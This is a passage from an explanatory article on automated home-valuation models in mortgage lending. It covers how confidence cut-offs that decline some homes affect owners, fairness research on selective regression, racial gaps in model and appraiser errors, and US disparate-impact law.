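Other limits also affect some places more than others. A limit on building age excludes much of an old town centre, and a rule requiring complete records can exclude a whole county if officials there never recorded floor areas. Confidence scores tend to be low in the same places, because models make larger errors where homes are old, altered, unlike their neighbours or rarely sold.

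### What a refusal costs the owner

American borrowers usually pay for the appraisal. A $600 fee is 0.3% of a $200,000 loan but 3% of a $20,000 one, so it is the greatest burden for people who borrow small sums against cheap homes. Borrowers also have to wait for the appraisal, and a buyer may lose the house to someone whose lender doesn't need one.

Some products depend on an instant value, so owners of declined homes can't use them. The iBuyers that Buchak and colleagues studied bought none of the hardest-to-price quarter of homes. Rural borrowers may also lose access to loans. In the Federal Register (2024), the agencies behind the AVM rule report a commenter's prediction that the rule's non-discrimination requirement could push community banks back to appraisals and discourage rural lending.

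A wrong value can hurt an owner far more than a fee. Suppose a home is worth $150,000, its owner owes $80,000, and the lender allows total borrowing of up to 80% of the estimate. With a correct estimate, the owner can borrow another $40,000. If the model values the home at $120,000, the owner can borrow only $16,000. If it values the home at $180,000, the owner can borrow $64,000 and end up owing 96% of what the home is worth. A right to request an appraisal mainly helps owners whose homes are valued too low, because few borrowers complain that an estimate is too high.

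### How declining can raise the error for a smaller group

Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* that declining can make the remaining values less accurate for a smaller group, even though it should make them more accurate for everyone.

Suppose an AVM values 900 homes in the suburbs and 100 in an old mill town, and half the homes in each place are new. In the suburbs, the new homes are nearly identical and the model errs by 4%, while owners have altered the old ones and it errs by 12%. In the mill town, the old homes are identical terraces with an error of 4%, and the new ones are one-off designs with an error of 12%. The program that predicts errors knows each home's age but not its location. Because 90% of its sales are suburban, it expects an error of 4.8% for new homes and 11.2% for old ones. The lender therefore declines every old home:

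| | Error if the model values every home | Error if it declines old homes |
|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 8% | 4% |
| Mill town | 8% | 12% |
| Both | 8% | 4.8% |

The overall error falls by 40%, but the error in the mill town rises by half. The owners of terraced houses there also pay for appraisals, even though the model valued their homes well.

Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in the annual medical expenses of 1,000 people, about a third of them men. As their model made fewer predictions, its error fell for women and rose for men. They held out only a fifth of the records for testing, including roughly 70 men, so chance may explain part of the rise.

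They propose a condition called monotonic selective risk, under which a stricter cut-off must never raise any group's error. For every group d and any two cut-offs τ < τ′,

E[ (Y − f(X))² | g(X) ≤ τ, D = d ] ≤ E[ (Y − f(X))² | g(X) ≤ τ′, D = d ]

Here Y is the price, f(X) the estimate, g(X) its predicted uncertainty and D the home's group. Shah and colleagues prove that the condition holds if f is the average price of homes that the model represents identically, g is the variance of their prices, and both are the same in every group. The mill town violates the last requirement because the prices of its new homes vary more than those of suburban homes with the same score. Adding each home's location to the error-predicting program's inputs would solve the problem, provided there are enough sales from the town.

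They also trained neural networks to meet the requirement approximately. On data about crime in 1,994 American communities, this lowered the error, averaged over all cut-offs, by about 14% for communities where at least 20% of residents were Black, but the overall error rose by about 5%. None of their tests involved house prices.

A later study did use house prices but tested fairness without letting the models decline to value any homes. In *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) trained several models on 232,057 homes in San Antonio. The models had no data on race, yet their predictions still varied with the racial and ethnic makeup of neighbourhoods. Adding a fairness constraint during training improved one measure of this by about 23% and another by 6%, while adjusting the data beforehand made no significant difference overall. The models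 predicted changes in the county's official valuations, not sale prices, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy.

### Errors in Black and White neighbourhoods

Zhu, Neal and Young (2024), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, compared a commercial AVM's estimates with about 62,600 sale prices from 2018 in the Atlanta and Memphis areas:

| | Majority-Black neighbourhoods | Majority-White neighbourhoods |
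|---|---|---|
| Average error | 36.3% | 13.8% |
| Average home value | $128,000 | $329,000 |
| Average age of homes | 46 years | 38 years |
| Homes in poor exterior condition | 46% | 34% |
| Distressed sales, such as foreclosures | 16% | 5% |
| Share of homes sold in a year | 8.8% | 7.5% |

Homes sold slightly more often in the majority-Black neighbourhoods, so a lack of sales doesn't explain the larger errors there. Lower prices explain much more, because an error of $20,000 is 16% of the average home's value in the majority-Black neighbourhoods but only 6% in the majority-White ones. Adjusting for county and home value shrank the gap from 22.5 percentage points to 4.8, and adjusting further for the variety of homes, local incomes, condition and other factors reduced it to 3.5. The adjustment for value may go too far, because a home that happens to sell cheaply has both a low price and a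 large percentage error.

A cut-off applies to the whole expected error, whatever its cause, so the unadjusted gap matters more for refusals than the adjusted one. If confidence scores were accurate, a single percentage cut-off would probably decline many more homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods. Zhu and colleagues don't report hit rates or confidence scores, so we can't tell from their study how many more.

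Measured in dollars, the errors were usually smaller in majority-Black neighbourhoods, so whether a lender measures error in percentages or dollars could largely determine whose homes it declines. The earlier rule, which weighed a $600 fee against the expected cost of error, would set the FSD cut-off at about 29% for the average home in the majority-Black neighbourhoods and 11% in the majority-White ones. But the looser cut-off has a drawback for owners, because a 25% error matters a great deal to someone whose home is most of their wealth.

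Veros, the AVM vendor, found no such gap in its own model. According to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*, the racial makeup of an area had almost no relationship with the model's median error. Veros has an obvious interest in this result, but both studies could be right, because they tested different models and the largest errors barely affect a median. In the majority-Black neighbourhoods that Zhu and colleagues studied, the errors had a standard deviation of 58 percentage points, so some very large errors probably raised the average considerably.

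### Larger errors and systematic bias

Zhu and colleagues found that the AVM was less accurate in majority-Black neighbourhoods, but they did not find that it consistently undervalued homes there. A systematically biased model errs mostly in one direction, as the boosted trees in Cook County did when they overvalued the cheapest homes.

A confidence score is much better at catching scattered errors than a moderate bias. Suppose a model undervalues homes in one neighbourhood by 5% on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 8%. The FSD is √(5² + 8²), or 9.4%, which passes a cut-off of 12%. In another neighbourhood the model has no bias, but its errors have a standard deviation of 14%, which exceeds the cut-off. The lender sends homes in the second neighbourhood to appraisers but keeps undervaluing homes in the first. Checking the average signed error in each neighbourhood would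 expose the bias.

Even that check can't detect discrimination that is already in sale prices. Researchers at Brookings, an American research institute, estimate that homes in Black neighbourhoods are worth roughly 21% to 23% less than they would be elsewhere, and attribute only a fraction of this to appraisal bias. A model that predicted those lower prices perfectly would have no error in a back-test. A lender can't add the difference back, because it needs to know what the home would sell for if the borrower defaulted.

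### Whether appraisers treat owners more fairly

When a model declines to value a home, the owner is left with an appraiser, whose value can also be unfair. *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* (Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues, 2024) used a federal database of millions of appraisals. It found that appraisers were at least 23% more likely to value a home below its contract price in majority African American neighbourhoods than in similar neighbourhoods with no African American residents, even after adjusting for who the appraiser was. If 8% of appraisals were below the contract price in neighbourhoods with no African American residents, about 10% would be in majority African American ones.

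Jackson (2024), in *Mind the Appraisal Gap*, also found that low appraisals were more common in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to minorities, particularly when the borrower also belonged to a minority. A low appraisal isn't necessarily wrong, since appraisers who know the contract price tend to value too high. It can help a buyer negotiate, but it can also prevent a sale or force the buyer to find more cash.

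These studies cover purchases, so they don't show how appraisers treat owners who want home-equity loans. They also don't compare appraisers with AVMs on the same declined homes. A lender can make that comparison by tracking the signed errors of both in each neighbourhood as homes sell. Until then, it shouldn't assume that sending a home to an appraiser makes the valuation fairer.

### The law on unequal refusals

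Some of the law is settled. The AVM rule requires lenders to have policies for obeying anti-discrimination laws, which the agencies said already applied to AVMs. A lender would break the law if it declined to value homes because of their owners' race, or if its staff granted exceptions more readily to White owners because of their race.

It is less clear whether a lender may use a neutral cut-off that declines more homes in Black neighbourhoods, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. The agencies prescribed no test for it, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Finalize Automated Valuation Model Rule* (2024) criticised them for giving no guidance on how to make AVMs comply.

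The answer now depends partly on which law applies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has ruled out disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act since 21 July 2026. Fair-lending groups have challenged the change in two lawsuits, and written arguments in one will continue into January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026).

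The Fair Housing Act is a separate law, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. The housing department, HUD, has proposed removing its own regulations on such claims and leaving the matter to the courts. Removing them wouldn't overturn the Supreme Court's decision. The removal was still a proposal in August, when HUD (2026) issued a further notice. States also have their own laws. New Jersey recently adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

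Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that lenders who follow the CFPB's new rule in good faith may be protected even if a court later rejects it. That protection comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it probably wouldn't cover claims under other laws.

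In a disparate-impact case, a lender would probably defend its cut-off as necessary for accurate values, and its opponents would look for a less discriminatory rule that worked as well. They might propose a cut-off based on dollar losses, or a $150 desktop appraisal where a full inspection adds little. Applying either to every borrower seems legally safer than loosening the cut-off only in Black neighbourhoods, which could itself be discriminatory.

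### Reducing the burden

Lenders should report hit rates and errors together for each type of neighbourhood. In the mill-town example, the hit rate is 50% in both places, but errors on accepted homes are 4% in the suburbs and 12% in the town. Someone who saw only the hit rates might think the two places were treated equally. Appraisals and later sales of the declined homes would also show that the model had valued the terraces well. Small lenders have too few loans for this, but vendors receive requests from many lenders and could publish the combined figures.

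Lenders could also pay for the appraisals that their own rules require. They would then have a reason to check whether an appraisal is likely to improve on the model's estimate enough to justify $600, which they have little reason to do when the borrower pays. A lender that makes 10,000 loans a year and sends 2,000 homes to appraisers would spend $1.2 million. If it spread that cost evenly, each loan would cost $120 more, and owners of ordinary homes would be paying for other people's appraisals. The lender might also advertise less in places where it expects to order many appraisals, so regulators would need to watch where its applications come from.

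Better data could prevent some refusals. Zhu and colleagues obtained ratings of exterior condition from aerial photographs for 98% of the homes in their Atlanta data and 90% in Memphis. But adjusting for condition reduced the remaining racial gap only from 3.6 to 3.5 percentage points, so condition data alone probably wouldn't close it. A lender can identify more useful data by recording which facts its appraisers correct on declined homes. If appraisers correct the floor area in 40 of 50 appraisals in a county, buying accurate floor plans for that county may be cheaper than ordering the next 500 appraisals.
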